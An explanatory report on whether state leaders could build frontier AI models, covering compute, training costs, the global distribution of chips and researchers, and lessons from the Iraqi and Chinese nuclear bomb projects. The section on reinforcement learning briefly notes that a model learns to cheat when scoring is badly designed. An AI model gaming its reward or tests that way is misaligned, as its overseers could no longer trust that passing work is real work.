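# Which state leaders could develop advanced AI, and who would build it for them

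## What it takes to build a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at a given date. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are frontier models when they are new. They can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer in place of an office worker. Many politicians see the ability to build such models as a source of national power. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren, speaking of AI, that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes the remark from the state-funded outlet RT.

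To build a frontier AI model, Putin, Xi Jinping, Kim Jong Un or an American president would have to find the machines and then pay, persuade or order other people to use them. These people are the leader's staff in a broad sense, meaning the officials, managers, engineers and researchers the leader depends on, whether or not the state employs them. Which leaders could develop advanced AI therefore depends on what goes into a model and who has to do the work.

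Debates about an AI arms race are often less about today's models than about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though people disagree about exactly what qualifies. When OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Whatever the definition, the systems in dispute are frontier models, and a leader who wants AGI starts with the inputs needed to build one.

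### The inputs

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The largest published parameter counts are about a trillion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. To train a model, computers work through an enormous body of examples and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The arithmetic is simple, but training requires a very large number of operations. Engineers count these in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and call the computing power used to train, test and run models "compute".

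Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Because these chips differ in speed, analysts usually compare them with the H100, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the trade is easier to police through export controls, which require a government licence before chips, tools or services go to certain countries or customers. About 72% of the compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The rest is spread across all other countries, including the middle powers (wealthy or technically strong states other than those two).

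Training a frontier model takes a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, calculated the power demand for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The surrounding hardware roughly doubles that, cooling and power conversion add another fifth, and actual draw averages about three quarters of the maximum, so each chip needs some 1.3 kilowatts. A training run on 100,000 chips therefore needs about 130 megawatts continuously for months. A company's total demand is far larger than that of a single run. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

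Epoch puts the cost of the Grok 4 training run at $490 million, and Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. So a rich leader could rent chips instead of owning them, if an owner is willing and allowed to rent them out.

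Building a frontier model also takes people who know how to use the money and chips. A laboratory, here, is a company or institute that trains its own large AI models, and nearly all the successful ones are companies. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia. A state with good universities and plenty of money may still lack institutional capacity, the ability to bring money, chips, people and management together and keep a long technical project working. This is the hardest input to measure and the one a leader is most likely to take for granted, because leaders can mistake giving an order for having it carried out.

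### From raw data to a working model

Building a frontier model begins with data. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law required OpenAI to publish, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. This material came from the public web, partners, private suppliers, users of OpenAI's products, older OpenAI models and experienced professionals recruited to produce examples of real office work. Engineers then filter the data and remove duplicates. Careful data selection can help a much smaller model compete with a larger one. According to Stanford HAI, better curation alone let OLMo 3.1 Think match Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

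In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this material, and the training program adjusts the model's weights after each batch to reduce its errors. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning this way. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so 100,000 of them must work together as a single machine for weeks or months.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software, and a checking program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers have to build the practice tasks and the scoring, and the model learns to cheat if the scoring is badly designed. They also use this stage to shape how the model behaves, such as whether it keeps to the limits a user sets.

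After training, the developer tests and deploys the model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's account of its model, describes tests of whether the model could turn software flaws into working attacks. The model did this well enough to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the version on general sale refuses the more advanced requests. OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users over the following days. Deployment also uses chips. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and running models for customers.

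Several of these steps require tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. Downloading web text takes little of it, but people need a lot to judge which mixture of data will make a better model, keep a huge pre-training run working properly, or design reinforcement-learning tasks that teach what they intend. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes the junior end of the job as "babysitting runs, staring at data, finding issues, fixing, rerunning". Little of this knowledge is public, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

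It is debatable how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. Researchers take their skills with them when they change employers, and outsiders have rebuilt famous systems from public descriptions with few details. Astra can now do some of the work of supervising a run, though Latent Space's example was a two-day job that cost about $100, far smaller than a run on 100,000 chips. It seems safest to assume that a state can hire people with tacit knowledge or learn it in time, but cannot create it by decree.

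### One training run in chip-days

In September 2025 the largest training run with a published Epoch estimate was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). That is a 5 followed by 26 zeros. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% of peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴, is a reasonable working figure for a well-run job. Then:

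$$\frac{5\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{4\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 1.25\times10^{12}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 14.5\ \text{million chip-days}$$

With 100,000 H100s the run takes about 145 days. With 10,000 it takes four years.

Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million H100-hours, or about 10.3 million chip-days, which implies that each chip averaged about 56% of its peak performance. Epoch cautions that both its numbers rest on vague public statements from xAI. Using the lower figure, the run would take a little over 100 days on the large cluster and almost three years on the small one, so the conclusion is the same.

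The 40% depends on the team's skill. A team that manages only 20% needs 29 million chip-days, which would keep its 100,000 chips busy for more than nine months. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic, because methods and chips improve so fast that a run started later would overtake them. Epoch's central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. If that trend held, the leader with 10,000 chips and a four-year run ahead could wait three years and then reach the same result in under eight weeks. But the frontier would have moved on by then, so waiting would do little to make up for a shortage of chips.

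Later frontier runs are probably larger. Brockman said Astra's training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H100. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the leading companies have stopped publishing the details, so larger runs may be missing. According to the same summary, the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100s two years.

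The final run is also the smaller part of the expense. Before it, a laboratory tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings allowed a comparison. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The OpenAI total comes from press reports of investor documents, which Epoch AI does not treat as completely reliable. Still, the estimated share is below a quarter at all three companies, despite their very different sizes. If Grok 4's $490 million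 final run were a similar fraction of the whole effort, the effort would have cost between $2 billion and $5 billion.

A developer needs the same chips for the final training run, for experiments and for serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. He said that tying up about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". A dictator could order such a run anyway, but would give up the experiments that would have shown how to do the next one.

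### Four things "develop" can mean

The claim that a leader could develop advanced AI can mean any of four things with very different requirements: leading the field, following it some months behind, reproducing an old model, or obtaining a model that someone else built.

To lead, a developer has to find out what works before anyone else has shown it. This requires every input above at the largest scale, especially experiments, most of which fail.

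A laboratory that follows the leaders saves part of that cost by copying their methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that such copying probably does not let a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep level with them. The follower still has to work out which methods matter and then take perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leaders move ahead. Leaders also copy from followers. A follower can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Epoch tentatively judges that this narrows a tenfold gap but does not close it.

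Reproducing an old model is far easier, and it gets easier every year. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. By You's estimate, an H100 is worth about three A100s, so about 8,300 H100s could do the same job in the same time. The 10,000 chips that would need four years to train Grok 4 could therefore train GPT-4 within three months. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could already do 23 such runs a month in late 2025. A government could truthfully announce a home-built model of this kind and still be more than three years behind the frontier.

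A state can obtain a model without training one. It can use an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, sometimes under a licence that limits commercial or other uses. Epoch AI judged in its review of 2025 that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available less than a year after they appear. A state could also steal a laboratory's unreleased weights by breaking into its computers or with the help of an insider. OpenAI encrypts the copies of the weights that it saves during training, one of several measures it took to secure its work on Astra. A state with few chips of its own has most to gain from either route, because running a model for a small number of users takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. However, the copied model does not improve over time, and copying it does not give a government the people who could build its successor.

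## Where the world's AI chips and researchers are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, with China a distant second. The serious counts all give that order, but their estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. Analysts have no register of chips, so they work from customs records, company accounts and announcements of new data centres, and they often measure different things under the same name.

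### Three counts of compute

The shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from the most recent count, which Epoch AI published in October 2026 and summarises in *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where the chips ended up, including those China makes itself.

People still cite an older pair of figures, about 75% and 15%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled the underlying data from company announcements, rankings of scientific supercomputers and web searches. They included clusters (groups of AI chips on one campus that can train a large model) with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster at the time. Their list of about 500 clusters covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, but they believed that the split between countries was broadly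 right, and the later import data support their figure for the American share.

China's share is harder to estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the dataset's Chinese figures as a lower bound, because its coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Yet the later estimate puts China's share lower than the dataset does. The dataset can understate China's compute and still overstate its share if it misses a larger proportion of the compute elsewhere. For instance, Pilz and colleagues found few of the chips that Google designs for its own use, and Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute.

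Old figures for each country's share of AI chips are also a poor guide to the present if some countries have been buying chips faster than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same pace, the chips in place in May 2025 made up little more than a quarter of the stock in October 2026.

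The lowest figure for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025, is a share of ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Smuggling could explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, when the world's stock was between 17 and 20 million on Epoch's figures. Adding those chips would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9%. (The smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, as Epoch AI points out, so rented foreign compute would come on top.)

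| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import data, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Where the chips of the years since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| Cluster data, 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | Performance of known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership data, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Home country of the companies that own the chips | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

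### Location, ownership and use

The American figures for location and ownership are almost the same, but they measure different things. A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and do computing for a customer in a third.

Even within one country, a cluster can pass through several companies before it reaches its user. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Oracle would probably lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the arrangement makes little difference to the US share of AI chips. Such arrangements matter more in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt campus and operate it with several American companies. OpenAI is to use the part called Stargate UAE. The ruler of the Emirates could cut off the electricity or send in the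 police, but neither would give him OpenAI's researchers or the means to train the next model.

Policy writing often blurs the difference between where AI compute is located and who controls it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States "controls" approximately 75% of the world's AI compute. That figure matches the share of known clusters located in the United States, but Pilz and colleagues warn that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can reach many clusters remotely.

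Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, mostly from chips it designed itself. All Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the top American companies. These estimates use each chip's rated speed, which does not fully reflect its performance in practice.

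Governments own much less computing power than companies do. In the clusters that Pilz and colleagues found, companies held 40% of the computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. In Epoch's ownership data, "China" means companies based in the People's Republic, not the Chinese state. So a national leader who wants many AI chips usually has to get them from a company, at home or abroad.

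A company that owns AI chips may not use all of them to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses at the big American companies: renting compute to customers, supplying their own laboratories, and running products such as search and choosing which ads to show. Epoch cannot tell which use takes the most compute. Google owns the equivalent of five million H100s, so its AI laboratory could use at most that many and may use far fewer.

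Training of large models appears more concentrated in the United States and China than AI hardware is. The commentator Dror Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database of notable models and found that, as of August 2026, the two countries accounted for nearly all of it. Yet the import data suggest that about 18% of the world's compute is in other countries. The database is selective and probably misses some models, but the gap is too wide for omissions alone to explain. Much of the hardware in other countries presumably runs existing models for customers, trains smaller ones or is rented to foreign users.

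### Rankings that count planned sites

Some rankings count chips that do not exist yet. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, put the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, and China seventh with 400,000.

Something is wrong with TRG's figure for the Emirates, because it exceeds the computing power of all the world's AI chips, which Stanford HAI put at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. TRG also gave the Emirates about 188,000 AI chips, each of which would have to match more than 120 H100s to produce that figure.

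TRG's figure of 23.1 million comes from Epoch AI's cluster dataset, which includes both working and planned sites and labels the planned ones. Two planned sites in Abu Dhabi account for 22.5 million of the total. Epoch AI guessed their computing power from their stated electricity supply and likely completion dates, 2029 and 2030, and described the results as very rough. The smaller site is also part of the larger campus, so TRG probably counted it twice.

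Planned projects also raised other countries' rankings. South Korea's total of 5.1 million H100-equivalents matches the capacity of a single three-gigawatt project planned for 2028. Three planned projects make up nearly all of Saudi Arabia's 7.2 million. About half of the American total seems to come from a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch had marked as unlikely. China ranked so low partly because little is known about its plans. Its total of 400,000 is less than Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips alone.

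Planned sites matter because some of them will open. Federal Reserve staff used the same data but charted planned clusters separately from working ones, and left China out of the chart of plans because they had too little information.

The number of data centres in a country is also a poor guide to how many AI chips it has. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Russia, with 251, has more than Japan, with 222. Most data centres hold ordinary servers for websites and business software, and the count gives a small building the same weight as a gigawatt campus.

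### Where researchers come from and where they work

Researchers are even harder to assign to countries than chips are. A researcher may grow up in China, take a doctorate in the United States and work in Britain, and could be counted under any of the three.

For several years the standard source on AI talent was a tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It sampled researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, perhaps the most important AI conference, and recorded where they took their first degree, as a rough stand-in for country of origin, and where they went on to study and work. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) summarises the results. In 2019, 29% of the researchers came from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022 the American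 share of employment had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%.

The claim that 70% of top machine-learning researchers work in the United States and China presumably comes from adding the two countries' 2022 shares. It is accurate for that sample but hides the most important change, China's growing share, because the combined figure was also 70% in 2019. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* gives newer figures of about 37% of top researchers at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones, or 69% together. The samples may not be strictly comparable, but across the three counts the combined share has hardly moved, while China's part of it has more than tripled.

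The share of NeurIPS presenters who began their careers in China has also risen, from 29% in 2019 to half in 2025, according to The Economist's data as reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. MacroPolo gives the same 2019 figure for researchers who took their first degrees in China, so "began their careers" probably means that they studied there.

America's position in AI also depends on researchers from China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that people of American or Chinese origin made up 75% of the top AI researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019.

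Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or currently work in" countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian at Google in California as well as a Chinese researcher in Paris. Many of the 87 could therefore be working in the United States, so the finding is compatible with the 70%. It also doesn't measure how many of these researchers would move if a government asked them to.

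Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Those years included visa delays, travel bans and American prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. If so few left under those conditions, a government should not count on a patriotic appeal to bring its researchers home. The study is weaker evidence about younger researchers, and Sheehan and Zhuang think that more of them now stay in China from the start.

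One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Yang counts as one author in a headcount, the same as anyone else. But some Chinese successes did not require foreign training. According to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, everyone on the team behind the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025 had studied only in China.

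Sources disagree on which country has the most AI researchers. Stanford HAI ranks the United States first for AI talent, while the research-data company Digital Science, as City AM reports, finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The two are probably counting different groups, since Stanford HAI includes developers as well as researchers. Stanford HAI also finds that the flow of such people into the United States has shrunk by 89% since 2017, so the American lead it reports depends largely on people who arrived earlier or grew up there. Switzerland and Singapore lead relative to population.

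### Authors and builders

A leader who wants a frontier model needs people who have built one, and counting authors is a poor way to locate them. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. AI World, a group affiliated with a European think tank, checked the authors' affiliations on all the accepted papers. Tsinghua University came first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, so three of the top four were universities.

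Companies build nearly all the notable AI models, but according to Stanford HAI they produced only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. They have probably become less willing to publish their findings, as they have with their training code, though they may instead have less to report than before.

The two kinds of work also call for different skills. A doctoral student can test a new idea on a few chips and write an excellent paper about it without ever having dealt with a failed training run on 100,000 chips. An engineer who can restart such a run may not have published anything for years. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024 (7.6% of the world total, compared with 7.3%), but that doesn't mean it is better placed to train a frontier model. Such rankings are also uncertain because 39% of the papers in the database could not be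 assigned to any country.

The number of people who have worked on a frontier training project must be far smaller than the number of authors, but it is hard to estimate. The 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, include 15 companies, of which eight are Chinese, six are American and one, LG AI Research, is South Korean. If each company had 200 people who worked closely on its largest training runs, the total would be 3,000. Fewer than that would have frontier experience, because some of these companies have never trained a frontier model. The 200 is a guess and could be several times too high or too low. But even 10,000 people would be a tiny group compared with a national workforce, and almost all of them would work for American or Chinese companies.

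### What a state's share predicts

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The United States produced fewer than two notable models for every Chinese one, although it has about seven times as much compute as China.

Stanford HAI's counting method explains part of the difference. Its models come from Epoch's database, whose editors choose models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are often cited. A small model can qualify as easily as a large one, so "notable" is a much lower bar than "frontier". Stanford HAI also counts a model for every country where an author's institution is based, so some models are counted more than once.

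Compute is a better guide to how large a state's models are. American models have generally used more training compute than Chinese ones, though Stanford HAI cautions that the comparison has become uncertain because American developers no longer publish their figures. Whether a state can train a particular model depends more on how many chips it has than on its share of the world's total. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's compute was about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Training Grok 4 took roughly 14.5 million chip-days at ordinary efficiency, so a state with that 1% could have done it in about 85 days, while a state with 1,700 chips would have needed about 23 years.

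So a state with a very small share of the world's AI chips almost certainly can't train a frontier model, though a modest share might be enough. The state with 1% could do the run only if one project used every chip for almost three months. In practice, those chips belong to several companies and universities that use them for other things, and a leader who requisitioned them would still need a team able to run them.

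National totals can also depend on very few organisations. LG AI Research produced four of South Korea's five notable models. OpenAI produced 19 and Google 12 (including the work of DeepMind, its London-based laboratory), compared with an American total of 50. Without those two companies' models, the United States would have had about 19, well behind China, even with the same share of the world's chips.

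## Leaders and scientists in two earlier bomb projects: Iraq and China

A state can have the equipment and the educated people for a large technical project and still fail to complete it. Some of the best-documented examples are nuclear weapons projects. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans pointed out that at least half of those begun since 1970 had definitively failed. He mostly blamed leaders who undermined their scientists' professionalism, and put much less blame on shortages of money or material.

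Hymans begins his evidence in *The puzzle of declining nuclear weapons project efficiency* with a list of 17 projects in which a government had firmly decided to build a bomb, leaving out states such as Sweden and Switzerland that only explored the option. All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, three succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), after an average of about 17 years. Six failed, although he was not quite certain that Syria's was over. The outcome of the tenth, Iran's, was still open.

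The decline is probably not a coincidence. Without Iran, ten of 16 projects succeeded. If those ten successes had fallen at random, the chance that they would include all seven early projects is

$$\binom{9}{3}\Big/\binom{16}{10} = \frac{84}{8008} \approx 1\%$$

The average times are shakier, since South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

The usual explanations don't account well for this record. Later projects should have been faster, because nuclear technology was better known and most of the later states already had a research reactor when they started. A lack of money doesn't explain the record either, because Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* found that the states that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from building nuclear weapons, made the work harder, but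 its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began.

### Two types of state

Hymans bases his own explanation on the work of the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and professional standards deter politicians from interfering in the technical work of officials. In a neo-patrimonial state, the ruler hands out posts and protection in return for personal loyalty, and little stops him from overruling an expert. These are two ends of a spectrum, and a state can move along it. The distinction differs from the one between democracy and dictatorship, because a dictatorship can have a strong bureaucracy.

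The type of state matters because a bomb project needs many educated people who cooperate, think for themselves and point out mistakes. In *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, Hymans (2012) argues that leaders help when they inspire these people and remove obstacles, and do harm when they try to micromanage the work.

A ruler who wants quick results offers rewards to favourites and threatens everyone else. Engineers learn that reporting bad news is dangerous, so they promise too much and report progress they haven't made. Managers then choose designs and deadlines based on false information, and people who know better keep quiet. Equipment fails, the project falls behind, and the ruler responds with more pressure. A ruler who cares more about the bomb is likely to interfere more, so a ruler's strong commitment can slow a project down.

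### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

Saddam's project had money, time and a capable scientist to lead it. In the years before 1981, he had dismissed or jailed many people in Iraq's nuclear programme. When its top scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, objected to the jailing of a colleague, Saddam detained him too. In 1981, Israel bombed Osiraq, a reactor Iraq was still building. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) describes how Saddam then released Jafar from house arrest, put him back in charge and committed to building a weapon. The attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a while the project went well.

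The main technical problem was enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the rare isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Jafar's team tried to do this with electromagnets. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) reports that in May 1987 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the project and abruptly switched it to gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Kamel set groups of scientists against one another and made them repeat work others had finished. He bought equipment on the black market so openly that foreign governments began to notice.

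In 1987, Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, about a sixteenth of the time Obeidi thought he needed. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Kamel had no reliable estimate to plan with because his behaviour had made it dangerous to give him one.

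By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent about $1 billion over roughly ten years on its bomb project and had produced no highly enriched uranium, the material for a bomb. After the war, inspectors found large, well-equipped secret plants, and many observers concluded from the equipment that Iraq had been months away from a weapon. Hymans thinks a well-motivated professional team could have used that equipment to build one in a couple of years, but that Iraq's scientists were by then exhausted, cynical and divided. In an interview with Keck, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, he added that their factions worried more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

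After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government also tried a short cut, a crash programme to make a single bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had bought under international safeguards. The plan called for the final weapons work by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of how outside powers pressed Iraq to disarm, treats this as a serious effort that the war interrupted. Hymans says technical problems had already stalled it, and he doubts that Saddam still believed in his scientists. When the American bombing began, the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their plants as human shields.

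Historians still disagree about how close Iraq came. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans objects that one cannot simply remove the invasion from the story, because it came from Saddam's own political needs and personality. That is fair, but it has more to do with Saddam's foreign policy than with how he treated scientists. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, mismanagement only delayed the bomb, and a war stopped it. Even without the invasion, a project that started around 1982 would have taken at least 12 years, compared with an average of seven for the early bomb projects.

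### China under Mao

China started its bomb project in 1955 and exploded its first device in 1964, three years ahead of its own target date. It did so even though it was poor and diplomatically isolated in the 1950s, famine struck at the end of the decade, and Mao was at least as inclined to interfere as Saddam.

Hymans, drawing on the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, gives much of the credit to the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen. Officials in Mao's China normally valued political reliability above expertise, but Nie put expertise first. He saw himself as serving the experts, and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." The scientists kept control of their work and were proud to be doing it for their country. They could also plan ahead based on a realistic view of the outside world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes an official who understood that the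 Soviet Union would not share its hydrogen-bomb technology, and therefore wanted theoretical work on that weapon to begin before the first atomic bomb had succeeded.

Nie also needed Mao to let him use his skill. According to Hymans's interview with Keck, the Communist Party was a real institution that could sometimes restrain Mao, whereas in Iraq Saddam was the state. One faction, around President Liu Shaoqi, wanted orderly administration, and Mao's faction wanted to break it up. The bomb project did very well when Liu's side was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was. *China's Nuclear Programme* similarly concludes that the party's Central Committee and the army protected the project from Mao's intervention, and it stresses that the party's support for the project never wavered.

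So China built the bomb under an authoritarian ruler because, for about a decade, Mao could not fully control the people building it. They lost that protection in the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against much of the party and the educated class. Officials sent leading scientists and engineers to work on pig farms, and the nuclear submarine project suffered badly. Hymans argues that a merely competent manager would not have had the bomb ready before the Cultural Revolution began, and that China would then probably still have had no bomb when it ended a decade later.

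That last claim may be too strong. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, so at least one part of the weapons programme finished its work during the upheaval. But China already had an atomic bomb and most of the theory, and a project still struggling towards its first explosion might have been easier to wreck.

Foreign help is another possible explanation for China's success. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) describes the project as mostly independent but says it benefited greatly from Soviet support and Western sources. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) rejects the common American view that China succeeded mainly through imitation and theft, arguing that this underestimates China's capacity for independent innovation. The Soviet help was probably valuable because China had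 an organisation able to use it. Libya, by contrast, bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant and plans for a bomb from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the project in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

### What the reviewers disputed

Three reviewers debated the book with its author in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). All three accepted that later projects had done worse and that bad management was an important cause, but they disagreed about how much it explained.

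Gaurav Kampani disputes the book's account of Iraq. He reads its evidence as showing that Saddam left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they still made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar for much of this, because he ran the project in an authoritarian way, kept teams from talking to each other and insisted on an unproven enrichment design over one that the Americans had already made work. Iraq was also short of technical workers and industry. The same regime built ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons, which is hard to explain if personal rule ruins technical work.

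Hymans answered that Saddam had always coerced the scientists, and that Kamel only made the pressure unbearable. He welcomed the idea of comparing different technologies but did not explain the missiles. Perhaps the missiles needed fewer new techniques to work together at once. If so, bad management would do the most damage to the largest and least familiar projects. Kampani's account of Jafar fits the theory more easily than he suggests, since a chief scientist can suppress his colleagues' judgement as effectively as a politician can. But it does mean that a ruler can't ensure good management just by staying out of the way.

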